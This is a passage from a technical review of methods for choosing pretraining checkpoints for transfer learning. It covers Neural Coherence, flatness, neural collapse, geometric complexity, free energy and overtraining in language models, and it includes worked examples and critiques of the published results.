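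Number the checkpoints from 0 to τ, where τ is the source optimum, the checkpoint that source validation would choose. Let c(a, b) be the Pearson correlation between the source and target curves from checkpoint a to checkpoint b. Neural Coherence gives each possible turning point i the score

S(i) = (i/τ) · c(0, i) − ((τ − i)/τ) · c(i, τ)

The score is high if the curves agree before i and disagree after it. It weights each correlation by the length of its interval. Any two points have a correlation of 1 or −1, so without the weighting, the last step of a noisy curve could determine the result.

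Suppose one moment in one layer takes these values:

| Epoch | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source inputs | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Target inputs | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The scores for the later turning points are:

| Turning point | Correlation before | Correlation after | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 200 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
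| Epoch 300 | 1.00 | −0.63 | 0.82 |
| Epoch 400 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Epoch 500 | 0.91 | −1.00 | 0.92 |
| Epoch 600 | 0.69 | – | 0.69 |

Neural Coherence selects epoch 400, where the target curve turns. The distance between the curves would have been misleading, since it stays at 2.0 until epoch 400 and then shrinks to 1.2. Guiroy and colleagues saw the same problem in a network trained on birds and tested on handwritten characters. The source and target activations drew closer from the start of training, while target accuracy was already falling.

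ABE uses only the second half of the formula to find the longest and strongest divergence before the source optimum. In the example, it also selects epoch 400, but narrowly, with a score of 0.33 against 0.32 for epoch 300.

### Combining the layers

ABE tries every layer and moment and uses the one pair with the strongest divergence. In a network with more than 200 layers, this means searching over 800 curves, some of which may diverge by chance. Neural Coherence therefore combines the layers:

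1. For each layer l, find the moment and turning point with the highest S. Call this turning point t_l.
2. Measure the layer's strongest divergence, the largest value of −((τ − i)/τ) · c(i, τ) over all moments and turning points.
3. Divide each layer's divergence by the total over all layers to get its weight α_l.
4. Select the checkpoint at t* = Σ α_l t_l.

In the example, the layer that turns at epoch 400 has a divergence of 0.33. Suppose a second layer turns at epoch 500 with a divergence of 0.17, and a third never diverges. Their weights are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so t* is epoch 433, and the nearest saved checkpoint is epoch 400.

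If no layer diverges, the formula for the weights divides zero by zero. The method then falls back on source validation, following its general principle of keeping the source optimum. Averaging across layers can also give an epoch that no layer indicates, for instance if half the layers turn early and half turn late.

### Few-shot learning

In the 2022 experiments, Guiroy and colleagues used meta-learning to prepare four-layer convolutional networks for tasks with very few examples. They trained the networks on six source datasets, including birds, aircraft and sketches, and tested them on other datasets. Each target task was to tell apart five classes given one labelled image of each. ABE used only the five images from a single target task, without their labels. The results are averages over 50 such tasks and three training runs.

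| Training method | Source validation | ABE | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 39.01% | 40.51% | 41.11% | 71% |
| Prototypical networks | 36.87% | 37.35% | 38.13% | 38% |
| Matching networks | 41.78% | 42.09% | 43.19% | 22% |

Overall, ABE closed 47.8% of the gap between source validation and the oracle, or about 0.8 of a possible 1.6 percentage points. It closed 69.2% of the gap in settings where source validation reached less than 95% of the oracle's accuracy, and 14.5% in the other settings. Guiroy and colleagues reported identical figures for Neural Coherence in 2025, so the two sets of results are not independent confirmations, although the published scoring rules differ slightly.

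Of the three training methods, only MAML changes the network's weights using the labelled images. It takes five gradient steps on them, which is a very limited form of fine-tuning. Prototypical and matching networks compare features directly, without further training. The largest gains came with MAML, but networks trained with it are built for this kind of rapid adaptation, unlike ordinary pretrained networks.

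The absolute gains were larger for a ResNet-18 trained on everyday objects and tested on handwritten characters. ABE raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 55.4% with MAML and from 57.3% to 62.9% with matching networks.

Using the same five images in a more obvious way did not work. Guiroy and colleagues gave the images random labels, trained a classifier on them at each checkpoint, and stopped at the checkpoint where the classifier's loss was lowest. This widened the gap to the oracle by 54.1%.

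The best stopping point also depended heavily on the target. For networks trained on the same source, the standard deviation of the best stopping time across targets was 39% of the stopping time chosen by source validation for MAML, 30% for prototypical networks and 21% for matching networks. A fixed rule, such as always stopping 25% earlier than source validation indicates, would therefore help on some targets and hurt on others. Choosing the stopping point with labelled data from a third dataset did worse than ABE for two of the three training methods.

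### A large image network

For the 2025 tests, Guiroy and colleagues trained ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with about 200 million parameters, on ImageNet for 600 epochs. Training took nearly two weeks on 32 GPUs. They then selected checkpoints for eight targets, using five unlabelled images each time, and averaged the results over many random draws of the images.

Four targets contain ImageNet categories in unfamiliar forms: sketches (ImageNet-Sketch), paintings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), photographs that earlier networks misclassified (ImageNet-A), and household objects seen from odd angles (ObjectNet). For these, the network kept its original ImageNet head and had no further training. The other four targets have different classes, so Guiroy and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the frozen backbone.

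| Target | New classifier? | Source validation | Neural Coherence | Oracle | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | No | 35.75% | 36.34% | 37.72% | 30% |
| ImageNet-R | No | 34.08% | 34.32% | 35.32% | 19% |
| ImageNet-A | No | 14.58% | 14.45% | 14.58% | – |
| ObjectNet | No | 36.55% | 36.51% | 36.55% | – |
| Food-101 | Yes | 41.72% | 43.80% | 44.45% | 76% |
| iNaturalist | Yes | 19.46% | 21.13% | 21.40% | 86% |
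| PlantNet-300K | Yes | 35.08% | 35.08% | 35.08% | – |
| EuroSAT | Yes | 74.87% | 74.53% | 74.87% | – |

The paper's text gives 82% for iNaturalist, but its own accuracies work out at 1.67/1.94, or 86%.

On four of the eight targets, source validation picked the best checkpoint, so Neural Coherence could only match it or do worse. Neural Coherence lost at most 0.34 points on these targets. They are a necessary control, because a rule that always stopped early would look good on Food-101 and fail on PlantNet-300K. Over all eight targets, Neural Coherence had an average regret of 0.48 points, compared with 0.99 for source validation.

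ABE did worse than source validation on all eight. On PlantNet-300K it reached 27.78%, more than seven points below the oracle. Relying on a single layer evidently fails in a deep network. In Guiroy and colleagues' plot of the selections for Food-101, the stopping times were scattered until the layers were weighted, which clustered them around the optimum. PARC and NCE, two label-based baselines, also did far worse than source validation.

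Selecting checkpoints with one unlabelled image reportedly worked better than using a validation set of 20 labelled images. But 20 images are a weak baseline, because they can measure accuracy only in steps of five points, and the checkpoints being compared often differ by one or two.

The printed margins of error, mostly below 0.1 points, cover only the random choice of the five images. All eight results appear to come from a single pretraining run, so they don't show how much the gains would vary across runs. Guiroy and colleagues also tested a vision transformer trained as a masked autoencoder. Its accuracy on EuroSAT peaked around epoch 750 while its source loss was still falling, and the checkpoint picked using Neural Coherence was near the peak. ConvNeXt-L's accuracy on EuroSAT had no early peak, so the need to stop early depends on the network as well as the target.

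Criteria that use only source data have had less demanding tests. Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, report zero regret on a run of 21 checkpoints, the best of which reached 89.75% on new test images. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) lists the same accuracy for its last checkpoint, at epoch 199, so taking the last checkpoint would have done equally well. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, mainly sought more reliable probabilities, and choosing again among checkpoints with nearly the best source accuracy changed average target accuracy by only 0.213 points.

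### Frozen features and later checkpoints

None of the ConvNeXt-L results measures accuracy after fine-tuning. Guiroy and colleagues froze the backbone so that accuracy would depend mainly on the selected checkpoint, and they acknowledge that this doesn't give state-of-the-art results. Freezing the backbone may also be why early checkpoints look good.

*Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning* (2022) compared training a new classifier on frozen features with fine-tuning the network, using checkpoints from the same ImageNet run and nine other benchmarks as targets. With frozen features, checkpoints from before the end of the standard 90 epochs did significantly better than the final one. With fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better, and target accuracy was highly correlated with ImageNet accuracy. The researchers attribute the difference to the order in which a network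 learns the components of its features.

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) likewise found that later checkpoints were generally more useful for fine-tuning. Accuracy after fine-tuning stopped improving at checkpoint 10 on hand-drawn sketches, but on photographs and clip art it kept rising until checkpoint 60, by which point accuracy on the pretraining task had levelled off.

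Accuracy after fine-tuning sometimes peaks at an early checkpoint, as in the particle-jet study described earlier. But if later checkpoints are usually better, Neural Coherence can improve little on source validation and could lose accuracy by stopping early. Its divergence signal comes from the features before fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning may repair any damage from the extra pretraining. Testing this would require fine-tuning all of ConvNeXt-L from checkpoints along the run, which Guiroy and colleagues did not do.

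### When the assumptions fail

Neural Coherence never selects a checkpoint later than the source optimum. In the few-shot experiments, the target optimum was never later either. The four ConvNeXt-L targets on which source validation was already best are weaker evidence of this, because if source accuracy peaked at the end of the run, there were no later checkpoints to compare.

The limit matters most when source loss is nearly flat. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that language models still tended to improve on downstream tasks after their pretraining loss had converged. On such a plateau, small fluctuations determine which checkpoint has the lowest source loss, and the best checkpoint to fine-tune may come later in the run.

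The method also needs target loss to have a single minimum. A long plateau breaks this condition but does no harm, because any checkpoint on it will do. *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation* (2014) found that accuracy on every target had levelled off by 200,000 training steps, and that stopping early helped only if the network was overfitting its source data. Two separate minima would be a bigger problem, because the formula divides the run only once and could pick the worse one.

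Even with a single minimum, activations may reach a turning point for reasons unrelated to the task. Because the calculation uses only inputs, it can't select different checkpoints for the earlier species and activity tasks, even if long pretraining on object categories helps one and erases information the other needs. Restricting the candidates to one run makes such conflicts less likely but doesn't rule them out.

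Besides source inputs, the user needs checkpoints saved throughout the run and the source validation results that locate the source optimum. Usually only the laboratory that trained the model has these checkpoints and results.

A checkpoint saved in the middle of a run may also be worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and an intermediate checkpoint misses that final phase. *EvoLM* (2025) found that language-model checkpoints taken after 20 or 40 billion tokens of a longer run did worse than models given a complete schedule of that length. Someone with enough compute could therefore use Neural Coherence to estimate a good training length and then train a new model with a complete schedule of that length, though nobody has shown that the best length would be the same for the new run.

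### Choosing pretraining data

Guiroy and colleagues also used the method to choose between two pretraining datasets, A and B. They replace training time with the proportion of each dataset in a mixture:

p_train = Ω p_A + (1 − Ω) p_B

As Ω falls from 1 to 0, the mixture changes from all A to all B. The comparison has three steps:

1. Train a network on each of several mixtures.
2. Going from A to B, measure how closely the target's activations follow those of inputs from B. Then go in the opposite direction and measure how closely they follow those of inputs from A.
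3. Choose the dataset with the higher coherence.

When the target was everyday objects, for example, the coherence was 96% in the direction of a texture dataset and 56% in the direction of handwritten characters, and the textures were indeed the better source.

The main test used five datasets. Each was the target in turn, and the method chose among the other four through a series of pairwise comparisons, again using five unlabelled images. The networks were small and trained with MAML.

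| Target | Source validation | Neural Coherence | Oracle | Best dataset chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Mini-ImageNet) | 29.4% | 35.5% | 46.1% | 88% of trials |
| Handwritten characters | 72.8% | 82.7% | 86.2% | 74% |
| Sketches | 55.6% | 55.6% | 55.6% | 98.7% |
| Traffic signs | 37.7% | 41.4% | 90.6% | 42% |
| Textures | 26.0% | 32.7% | 32.8% | 98.7% |

Neural Coherence matched or beat source validation on every target. Source validation is a weak baseline, since validation accuracy on different source datasets partly reflects how easy each dataset is. In two rows, the reported accuracy is also too low for the reported selection rate. Choosing the best source for everyday objects in 88% of trials would give an average accuracy of at least 0.88 × 46.1 = 40.6%, more than the 35.5% reported. For traffic signs, even guessing at random in the other 58% of trials would bring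 the average to about 50%, not 41.4%. Either the accuracies or the selection rates for these targets must mean something other than what the paper describes.

### Why an unordered model zoo is harder

The mixtures show that Neural Coherence needs a gradual path from one candidate to another. Two models downloaded from a model zoo have no such path between them. The correlation between source and target activations could still be computed over a set of models, and shuffling the set wouldn't change it. But the turning point depends on the order of the models, so each ordering could give a different one.

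Activations from different architectures may not be comparable either. Layer 12 of a ResNet and layer 12 of a transformer do different jobs and produce numbers on different scales. Within a training run, each layer is compared only with the same layer at earlier and later checkpoints.

Differences in training recipes add further noise, so a simple criterion that works well among candidates with the same recipe can work poorly among candidates with different ones. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) measured the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the accuracy of linear classifiers on frozen features. The correlation was 0.99 for networks retrained in a uniform way for the study, but only 0.37 for publicly available checkpoints.

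If a zoo includes whole training runs, one can use Neural Coherence to narrow the candidates to one checkpoint per run, then compare those checkpoints using a different criterion. Five unlabelled images don't help much with the second step, because a run's turning point doesn't indicate how accurate its best checkpoint is compared with another run's.

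## Can a checkpoint be chosen from pretraining data alone?

Neural Coherence needs only five target images, but a laboratory still pretraining a general-purpose model may not have even those. It does have the saved weights, the source inputs and often the source labels. A score computed from these alone gives a checkpoint the same value for every target task, so it can work only if some checkpoints are better starting points for most tasks.

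Source validation loss can be computed from pretraining data alone, but it can't separate checkpoints with nearly the same loss, which are common late in training. Researchers have looked for other properties that might distinguish them.

### Flatness of the pretraining loss

A checkpoint is in a flat region if small changes to its weights barely raise the pretraining loss L. One measure is the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives:

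tr(H) = Σᵢ ∂²L/∂wᵢ²

A lower trace means a flatter region.

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* tested flatness on language models trained on artificial text. Because the researchers knew the rules that generated the text, they could calculate the lowest possible loss and compare models that had almost reached it. They trained one 235-million-parameter transformer normally and another with an extra objective meant to spoil its features. Both had a loss of 3.20. The normal model had a trace of 8.0 and 55.7% accuracy on a test task, while the spoiled model had a trace of 19.3 and 50.2% accuracy.

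The checkpoints of a single run showed the same pattern. After the loss had converged, the trace kept falling, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another. The researchers attribute this to gradient noise, which persists even at the lowest possible loss because text is never fully predictable. The noise moves the weights among solutions with equal loss, and the researchers prove that with a very small learning rate it drives the weights towards flatter solutions. For a toy language of matching brackets, they also prove that the flattest solution learns the feature the target task needs.

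In both datasets where the trace was tracked over time, the target text came from the same distribution as the source text, so the results don't cover transfer to new kinds of data. Much longer runs may also behave differently, since language models can become more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues.

The trace can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. For example, if a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and its loss is (ab − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs, but the trace is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) cites earlier work that found the same problem in networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. The problem is probably less serious for neighbouring checkpoints from one run than for models with different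 training recipes.

### Neural collapse

When a network trains for a long time on labelled classes, the features of each class gather around their average, and the averages spread out until they are about equally far apart. This is neural collapse. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, measure it for two classes i and j with

V(i, j) = (Varᵢ + Varⱼ) / (2‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖²)

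where μᵢ is the average feature vector of class i and Varᵢ is the average squared distance from it. If both classes have a variance of 1 and their averages are 10 apart, V is 0.01. Complete collapse gives 0.

Their argument for transfer has two steps. They first assume that the source and target classes are random draws from the same pool of classes. The expected V for two new classes is then at most the average V for the source classes, plus terms that shrink as the number of source classes grows, as long as the network keeps all the class averages apart. The second step bounds the error of a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class average. With k target classes and n labelled examples of each, the expected error is at most

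16(k − 1) V (1 + 1/n)

For five classes with five examples each, the upper bound on the error is 7.7% when V is 0.001 but 77% when V is 0.01, which is hardly better than guessing. The bound is tighter if the features of each class are distributed symmetrically.

Experiments by Galanti and colleagues show why ranking checkpoints by their collapse on source data is risky. They trained networks on between 5 and 60 source classes, froze the features, and fitted a linear classifier to a few examples of new classes. With more source classes, the new classes collapsed more and accuracy rose, but the source classes tended to collapse less because more classes are harder to separate. Ranking these networks by source collapse would therefore tend to put the worst ones first. This is consistent with the theory, because the bound also includes terms that source collapse doesn't measure, and these shrink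 with more source classes.

*Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar reversal with the number of source classes held constant. Li and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of data augmentation and adversarial training, then trained linear probes on CIFAR-10. They measured collapse by comparing the spread within classes to the spread between classes, so a high value means little collapse. Networks with less collapse on the source data transferred better, but only up to a value of about 1.0. In another experiment, the trend continued past 2.0. The trend must end at some point, because an untrained network has very little collapse and useless features, but Li and colleagues found no general way to locate that point. Collapse on the target data was a more reliable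 sign of good transfer, but measuring it requires target labels.

### A score from within-class variation

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Pre-trained Models Are from Neural Collapse on the Target Dataset*, introduced NCTI, a score that estimates how close a network's target features already are to the collapsed state that fine-tuning should produce. It adds three terms, which measure the variation within classes, the rank of the feature matrix, and how well the class averages work as a classifier. The full score uses target labels.

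Wang and colleagues also computed the three terms of the NCTI score on a sample of the source data. Networks with more variation within the source classes tended to perform better after fine-tuning, with an average weighted tau of 0.725 over 11 target datasets. The full NCTI score, which uses target labels, averaged 0.726 on their 11 supervised networks. They suggest that an unsupervised score could be based on the compactness of source classes. Such a score would still need source labels, so it wouldn't suit most language models or self-supervised backbones.

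This result is the opposite of what neural collapse theory seems to recommend. One possible reason is that a network whose features for "dog" have collapsed to a point can no longer tell breeds apart, and a new task may depend on those differences. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, also describe recent studies as linking more variation within classes to better transfer.

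A source-only score ranks the networks identically for all 11 targets, so it can average 0.725 only if the true rankings are similar from one target to the next. The supervised networks had different architectures, from small MobileNets to a 152-layer ResNet, and some are better overall than others. The result doesn't show that variation within classes can distinguish checkpoints that share an architecture.

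### Geometric complexity

Flatness measures what happens when the weights change. Geometric complexity measures how much the features f(x) change when the input changes:

GC = E ‖∇ₓ f(x)‖²

The average is over source inputs, and the gradient covers every feature and every input coordinate. The estimate requires no labels, and a small sample of inputs and features is enough to make it stable.

Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2024), in *The Impact of Geometric Complexity on Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, connect it to neural collapse through the Poincaré inequality, which holds for many data distributions. It states that a function's variance is at most a constant c times its average squared gradient. In other words, features that change slowly everywhere can't vary much overall. With k source classes whose averages are a distance dᵢⱼ apart, this gives

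average V ≤ (c · GC / (k − 1)) · Σ 1/dᵢⱼ², summed over pairs of different classes

Low geometric complexity thus limits V on the source, and Galanti and colleagues' argument extends the limit to new classes. The extension also requires each target class to be a mixture of source classes, as "dog" is a mixture of the breeds in ImageNet. Munn and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is hard to verify in practice, and it is impossible to verify when the target is unknown.

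In their experiments, raising the learning rate, using smaller batches and penalising large weights more strongly all lowered geometric complexity on the source data. Each change also increased collapse on new classes and raised accuracy with five labelled examples per class. These tests kept the backbone frozen.

Like ETran's energy score, geometric complexity (GC) depends on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature quadruples both GC and the squared distances between classes, so the bound stays the same, but a ranking by GC alone would change. The link to collapse also doesn't hold for language models, where each token in the vocabulary is a class. There are usually far more tokens than features, so the class averages can't all be equally far apart.

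### Free energy

Munn and Wei start from the idea that a checkpoint is a good starting point if many of the weights near it work well on the target. Let K¹(w) be the target loss of weights w, measured as the excess over the lowest possible loss, and let m be the number of target examples. The local marginal likelihood is

Z¹ = ∫ exp(−m K¹(w)) φ(w) dw

The integral covers all backbones within a fixed distance of the checkpoint, and the prior φ sets how much each counts. The exponential is close to 1 if a backbone's loss is well below 1/m and close to 0 if it is well above, so Z¹ roughly measures the volume of good weights nearby. The free energy on the target, called the downstream free energy, is F¹ = −log Z¹, so a lower value means more good weights.

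For large m, it splits into two parts:

F¹ ≈ m K¹(w¹) + λ¹ log m

Here w¹ is the best set of weights in the neighbourhood. The first part measures how well those weights fit the target, and the second measures complexity through λ¹, the local learning coefficient.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define this coefficient by volume. Let V(ε) now stand for the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume usually follows

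V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. Two examples with two weights show the difference:

| Loss near the minimum | λ | Area of good weights when ε falls to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | One sixteenth |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | One half |

As the standard gets stricter, a much larger volume of weights stays good under the second loss, so it has the lower complexity. For an ordinary bowl, λ is d/2, where d is the number of weights. In neural networks it is usually much lower, because many changes to the weights hardly affect the output. The definition also explains the logarithm in the free energy. With m target examples, the good weights are those with a loss within about 1/m of the minimum. Their volume is proportional to m^(−λ), so its negative logarithm is λ log m plus a constant.

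Unlike the trace of the Hessian, λ doesn't change when the weights are rescaled. In the earlier example with the loss (ab − 1)², it is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). This can also be a drawback. Anguita and colleagues showed that splitting the same coefficient differently between two layers can change what a network learns in fine-tuning, and λ doesn't reflect that difference. The free energy can reflect it, because it is computed over a neighbourhood of fixed size, but it can also change when rescaling doesn't affect accuracy. Munn and Wei accept this because the normalisation layers and weight penalties in most modern networks prevent simple rescaling.

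### Replacing the target with the source

Computing F¹ requires target data. Munn and Wei therefore define a pretraining free energy in the same way, using the source loss K⁰ and its own coefficient λ⁰, and prove a bound that relates the two:

K¹(w¹) + λ¹ (log m)/m ≤ M K⁰(w*) + D + λ⁰ (log m)/m

The left side is the downstream free energy divided by m. On the right, w* is the checkpoint, and M is the largest ratio of target density to source density. M is at most 2 if no input-label pair is more than twice as common in the target as in the source. D measures how much the label probabilities for the same input differ between source and target, and is the same for every checkpoint.

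The proof combines three claims:

1. The best weights near the checkpoint do at least as well on the target as the checkpoint itself, so K¹(w¹) ≤ K¹(w*).
2. Reweighting the source data to resemble the target multiplies the source loss by at most M, so K¹(w*) ≤ M K⁰(w*) + D.
3. The target is no more complex than the source near this checkpoint, so λ¹ ≤ λ⁰. This is an assumption.

The second claim is correct if source and target differ only in how common each input is. It can fail if the same input has different label probabilities in the source and target. Suppose there is one input with two possible labels, which are equally likely in the source but have probabilities of 90% and 10% in the target. Then M is 1.8 and D is 0.368. A checkpoint that predicts 40% and 60% has a source loss of 0.020, so the claim implies a target loss of at most 0.405, but the target loss is 0.551. The claim still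 holds if the checkpoint fits the source perfectly. Otherwise, the proof needs a further condition.

Even where the bound holds, it doesn't guarantee the right choice. For example, checkpoint A may have a downstream free energy of 10 and an upper bound of 40, while checkpoint B has a free energy of 20 and an upper bound of 30. Choosing the checkpoint with the smaller upper bound selects B, although A is better.

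M is also infinite if the target contains something that never occurs in the source. Munn and Wei's example is a network pretrained only on horses and fine-tuned only on cars. They try to avoid this by pretraining on a larger and more varied set of classes than the target has. But the target classes in their experiments don't appear in the pretraining data, so strictly speaking the bound doesn't cover those experiments.

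The theory differs from ordinary fine-tuning in two further ways. The neighbourhood in the definition keeps the pretraining head fixed, but fine-tuning replaces it. And the proof that low downstream free energy limits test error covers only Bayesian fine-tuning, which averages the predictions of many sets of weights. Munn and Wei list the lack of a direct link to ordinary fine-tuning among the limitations of their work.

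### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Multiplying the right side of the bound by m and dropping D, which is the same for all checkpoints, gives the selection rule. Choose the checkpoint with the lowest value of

m M K⁰(w*) + λ⁰ log m

A simpler checkpoint can win even if its source loss is higher. This happens when

m / log m < (1/M) · (difference in λ⁰) / (difference in K⁰)

For example, suppose the simpler checkpoint's complexity is 50 lower, its loss is 0.05 higher, and M is 2. The right side is then 500, so the simpler checkpoint is the better choice up to about 4,170 target examples.

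| Target examples | Penalty for the higher loss | Saving from the lower complexity | Preferred checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 230 | Simpler |
| 1,000 | 100 | 345 | Simpler |
| 4,170 | 417 | 417 | Tie |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 461 | Lower loss |

The rule thus supports choosing by source validation when the target dataset is large, and choosing the simpler checkpoint when target examples are scarce or the losses are equal. The ranking can therefore depend on the size of the target dataset, but not on what the labels mean.

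Less intuitively, if M rises from 2 to 10 because the target is less like the source, the rule selects the simpler checkpoint only up to about 650 examples. It therefore gives the source loss more weight when the source is a worse guide to the target. This weighting follows from minimising an upper bound in which M multiplies the source loss, and may not reflect how fine-tuning behaves.

### Estimating free energy by sampling

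Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a real network. Munn and Wei estimate it with a localised version of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), which Lau and colleagues had adapted for this purpose. It is the average of n L⁰(w) over random weights near the checkpoint, where n is the number of source examples and L⁰ is the training loss. The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD):

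1. Start at the checkpoint and freeze the head.
2. Compute the gradient on a random batch of source data and move the backbone's weights slightly downhill. Multiply the gradient by 1/log n, which lets the weights wander further than in normal training.
3. Pull the weights back towards the checkpoint and add random noise.
4. Record the loss, and repeat from step 2.
5. Average the recorded losses and multiply by n.

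The rise in loss gives an estimate of complexity:

λ̂ = (n / log n) · (average loss − loss at the checkpoint)

With 38,400 source images, log n is 10.56. If the loss is 0.010 at the checkpoint and averages 0.035 nearby, λ̂ is about 91 and the WBIC is 38,400 × 0.035 = 1,344. Of this, 384 comes from the checkpoint's own loss and 960 from complexity.

Furman and Lau found that the estimates of λ were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These are the most realistic networks whose true λ is known. In a small ReLU network, SGLD also agreed with a slower sampling method that uses all the data at every step. However, SGLD has no formal guarantee, and as of 2024 no one had calculated the true values for a deep nonlinear network. The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging it can lower λ but never raise it.

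The theory also assumes that the checkpoint is at a local minimum of the loss, but a checkpoint from the middle of a run usually isn't. The sampler may then reach nearby points with lower loss, which makes λ̂ too low or even negative.

Munn and Wei use the WBIC only to compare checkpoints with the same source loss. If the losses differ, the WBIC doesn't apply the selection rule correctly, because it multiplies the loss by n whatever the size of the target dataset. Suppose there are 25 target examples, M is 2, and both formulas multiply the complexity by log n. The rule would then multiply the loss by about 164, while the WBIC multiplies it by 38,400, more than 200 times as much. A laboratory could estimate λ⁰ separately and put it into the rule, but it would have to guess M, which nobody can measure without target data.

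### Tests on small image networks

Munn and Wei pretrained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-FS, a version of CIFAR-100 with 64 classes for pretraining and 20 different classes for testing, with 600 images per class. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum (how much each training step continues the previous one) one at a time. Training with five random seeds for each of the 17 settings gave 85 checkpoints, all from the end of training.

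They then attached a new head and ran 100 steps of limited fine-tuning. One test used 80% of the images from all 20 new classes. The other, the five-shot test, used five images from each of five classes and averaged the accuracy over 100 such tasks. The table shows Pearson correlations with accuracy.

| Measure on source data | Limited fine-tuning, 20 classes | Five-shot fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
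| Free energy (WBIC) | −0.820 | −0.890 |
| Geometric complexity | −0.767 | −0.443 |
| Neural collapse | −0.632 | −0.188 |

The theories predict negative correlations, since lower values of all three measures are supposed to be better. Free energy has the strongest correlation in both tests, slightly ahead of geometric complexity with the larger target dataset and far ahead in the five-shot test. This fits the trade-off, in which complexity matters more when examples are scarce. Munn and Wei also plot results for a VGG-16 network on mini-ImageNet, a small set of ImageNet classes. Lower free energy again accompanies higher accuracy, but they give no correlations.

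In this study, more collapse on the source went with better transfer. Wang and colleagues found the opposite, as did Li and colleagues up to a threshold. This study varied optimiser settings, one of the others varied architectures, and the third varied augmentation and adversarial training. Whether more collapse goes with better or worse transfer evidently depends on why the checkpoints differ, so a user who doesn't know the reason can't tell whether to look for more collapse or less.

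The most important comparison missing from Munn and Wei's paper is with source validation. They plot the training loss, which often fell to nearly the same value for different settings, but they report no correlation for accuracy on held-out source images. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum lowered the estimated λ and also raised held-out accuracy. Source validation might therefore have ranked Munn and Wei's checkpoints just as well.

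Small differences in training loss may also explain part of free energy's success. With 38,400 images, a 0.01 difference in the checkpoint's loss changes the WBIC by 384, as much as a difference of 36 in λ. A correlation for λ̂ alone would show how much complexity contributes.

The 85 checkpoints come from only 17 settings, and seeds of the same setting are likely to give similar results, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with 85 independent checkpoints. Munn and Wei don't report the regret of picking the checkpoint with the lowest free energy. They tracked free energy during training, but the correlations compare only the final checkpoints of different runs and don't show whether free energy can pick the best checkpoint within one run. The backbone's weights barely changed in fine-tuning, and a criterion based on weights near the checkpoint may be less informative when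 full fine-tuning moves them further.

### Computing cost

Each WBIC estimate on CIFAR-FS took 3,000 sampling steps with 2,048 images per step, or about 6.1 million images. A pretraining run of 50,000 steps with 512 images per step processes 25.6 million, so scoring one checkpoint takes roughly a quarter as much computation as training the network. Scoring also processes 480 times as many images as the 100-step fine-tuning on 20 classes. That much computation is reasonable only if there are no labels for fine-tuning. Scoring dozens of checkpoints from one run would take far more compute than the run itself.

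Munn and Wei describe free energy as challenging to calculate for models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. They propose instead finding ways to lower it during pretraining with little compute and without measuring it. In their experiments, larger learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum lowered free energy. A laboratory could use these settings to produce better checkpoints, but it would still need another criterion to choose among those it has already saved.

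## Is a language model's last checkpoint the best one to fine-tune?

Developers usually fine-tune a language model from the last checkpoint of its pretraining run, and source validation tends to lead to nearly the same choice. Checkpoints from throughout pretraining are public for a few models, including OLMo and Pythia, so researchers can test whether an earlier one would have been better.

### Catastrophic overtraining

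In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned six checkpoints of the one-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B, saved after 0.04, 0.5, 1.5, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. They used three fine-tuning datasets. Anthropic-HH, with 180,000 examples, and a sample of 200,000 examples from TULU both pair instructions with good answers. The third, LLaVA, teaches a language model to answer questions about images. For each checkpoint, the researchers tried several learning rates and kept the one that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task.

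Before fine-tuning, the model improved with every increase in pretraining. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the checkpoint at 3.1 trillion tokens did worse than the one at 2.4 trillion. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model, and about 2% lower on general tests of reasoning and knowledge. The later checkpoint did no better on these tests than the one at 1.5 trillion tokens, which had about half as much pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

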